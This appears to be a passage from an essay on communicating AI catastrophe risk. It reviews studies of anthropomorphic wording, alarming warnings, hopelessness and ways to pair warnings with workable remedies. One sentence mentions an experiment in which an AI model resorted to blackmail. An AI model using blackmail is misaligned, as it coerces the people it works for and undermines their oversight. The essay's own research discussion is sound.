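Some critics object to sentences such as "the model thinks" because they may make AI seem more capable or frightening than it is. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people articles about AI with or without such wording. The wording made little or no difference to their views on subjects including loss of control, jobs and safety testing. Years of exposure might have an effect that a single reading didn't, but improving other parts of a warning is probably a better use of a communicator's time.

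In the same study, 97 people read a more alarming packet, with extracts about catastrophic risks, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and an experiment in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. Afterwards, they thought AI had a worse effect on society and were less confident that testing could make it safe. Of the results in these studies, this drop in confidence comes closest to showing that a warning about AI weakens belief in a remedy.

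Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, they first asked whether testing could eliminate flaws, and afterwards whether it could prevent unexpected outcomes. People may have found it harder to answer yes to the later questions.

Agreement with the statements about losing control of AI fell in all five groups, including the doomsday group, probably because the later statements were more extreme. It fell by 0.14 points after the doomsday packet and by 0.29 to 0.75 points after the others. Making the same comparison between groups on safety testing would show how much of the lost confidence was due to the doomsday packet. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question stayed the same.

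### What the tests measured

None of these tests reported a measure of hopelessness. The table gives the nearest thing that each of them measured.

| Test | Closest measure to hopelessness | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Whether regulation would work, and how hopeful readers felt | A reader can feel little hope without expecting the worst |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | None in the message test | People only chose between messages |
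| Engagious | Doubts that came up in discussion | Nobody counted them |
| Ward's study of vivid stories | How controllable the risk seemed | Most stories were about lesser harms than extinction |
| Hou and colleagues | Confidence in safety testing | The questions changed, and testing is only one remedy |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Intention to vote against cuts to satellite security | The experiments were not about AI risk |
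| Kestin and Soares | None | They asked about risk, confidence and priorities |

Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments have the same gap, and researchers could fill it with the same few extra questions that pollsters need. They should also give participants something to do, because the gloomy climate message increased sharing but reduced tree planting. They should then question participants again a few weeks later.

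### What was missing from Coxon's warning

After Coxon's post, an arts and culture reporter asked Forlini for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini complained that Coxon hadn't said what to do. He named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign, so she thought his warning was "more likely to create anxiety than change".

That is a little unfair, since Coxon did suggest that a temporary ban on more capable models might be part of the solution. But he didn't tell an arts reporter how she could help bring one about. Forlini also wanted documents showing that the companies had been negligent, which is a separate complaint. Leaked emails might have made readers more certain of the danger without making it any clearer what they should do.

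Her prediction about anxiety remains untested. The warning prompted senior figures, including Amodei, to call for slower development, so it may have had more influence on people who already had power.

The invented warning below shows how a writer could supply what was missing.

| Change | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | "AI will kill us all within ten years. The companies building it won't stop." |
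| Name a response that could work | "The companies won't stop on their own. A law could bar them from training more powerful systems until independent inspectors were satisfied that they could be controlled." |
| Say who can carry it out | "Congress can pass that law. A Senate committee votes on it in March, and you can phone your senator before then." |
| Say how uncertain the forecast is | "I think there is about a one in ten chance that AI will kill us all within ten years. Other researchers give much higher or lower figures. The law would reduce the danger, but it wouldn't protect us from systems built in countries without one." |

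Adding "on their own" to "the companies won't stop" turns a claim of inevitability into a reason for someone else to stop them.

The best-supported approach is to name a workable response. Bigsby and Albarracín's review of health messages and Roniger's results on regulation both support it. In Engagious' groups, conservatives distrusted "more regulation" but were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents or to have a way to switch off their AI in a crisis. Participants in the first round supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

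The case for telling readers who can act is mostly theoretical. Readers need some sense of collective efficacy, and a remedy that nobody seems able to carry out is unlikely to provide it. Some liberals in the focus groups liked the proposed rules but expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A warning should therefore identify who would enforce a law as well as who would pass it. The same health research suggests that merely assuring readers they can make a difference may not help.

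Stating the uncertainty is good practice because it is honest, but it may not persuade anyone. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement about an uncertain future made people less willing to sign a petition. But readers found Roniger's fearful article less credible than the other articles, and some of Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants rejected details that seemed too extreme. Admitting doubt might make a warning easier to believe. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same warning and remedy, and telling only half of them how much experts disagree.

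### When hope misleads

The obvious objection is that urging people to phone a senator may calm them without reducing the danger, if no law under discussion would prevent a catastrophe.

Roniger's experiment shows how this could happen. The hopeful article raised perceived risk less than the fearful one, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive of a pause. Some of these readers were too relaxed if safety research is going badly, but if it is going well, the fearful article misled its readers by leaving that out. No experiment on readers can establish which article was more accurate, because that depends on AI and not on how people feel about it.

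Hope is less likely to make people complacent if it is about what an action would achieve, rather than a belief that everything will be fine. When a river is rising, for example, telling residents that the flood wall will probably hold may persuade them to stay at home when they should leave. Telling them that the road north is open until midnight gives them hope of reaching safety if they leave in time.

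Even then, people may settle for too little. Someone who has phoned a senator once may feel they have done their part. Trippenbach and colleagues see a similar danger in their own strategy. A campaign about everyday harms might win parental controls or warning labels that satisfy the public without making powerful systems any safer.

### Whether to soften a bleak forecast

People who expect an AI catastrophe disagree about how to tell others. Yudkowsky and a colleague at MIRI argued for stating the forecast plainly.

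A campaigner who had tested media reports about extinction defended plain warnings, arguing that people cope with emotions fairly well and have a right to know. The campaigner sometimes felt stressed after becoming convinced of the danger, but never regretted learning about it, because it led to meaningful work. This is one person's experience, and most people who hear a warning can't make a career of addressing the danger.

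Someone planning a similar project objected that success shouldn't mean giving more people "a new nightmare to stress them out", and suggested measuring support for safety research instead. The two views are compatible. A campaign can tell people about a danger because they have a right to know, and still treat their distress as a harm it should try to reduce.

Trippenbach and colleagues would rather start with jobs and children. They hope that rules prompted by these concerns, such as safety tests and independent audits, will later help prevent catastrophes too. This approach is honest if the campaigners care about jobs and children and are open about their other aims. A father who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots could reasonably feel used if he learns that its organizers were mainly trying to prevent extinction. The script in Engagious' focus groups avoids this problem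 by starting with present harms and then discussing catastrophe in the same message.

Others want more stories about AI going well alongside the warnings. The psychologist Per Espen Stoknes has similarly argued that people turn away from constant messages of doom about climate change. But good news has to be believable too. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants doubted its claims about longer lives, more food and a booming economy.

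Much of this disagreement is about emphasis, which a communicator can change without lying. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 60% can leave out gruesome details, speak calmly and spend most of a talk on what governments could do. They would be deceiving the audience if they said the chance was 10%, even if they meant it kindly.

Communicators who believe that nothing will work are the hardest case, because they can't honestly offer a remedy. But "AI could kill everyone" and "governments will never agree to stop it" are separate forecasts, and an AI researcher has special knowledge mainly about the first. The researcher can give the second as a personal opinion, say what would have to change for it to be wrong, and mention that other well-informed people are working toward that change.
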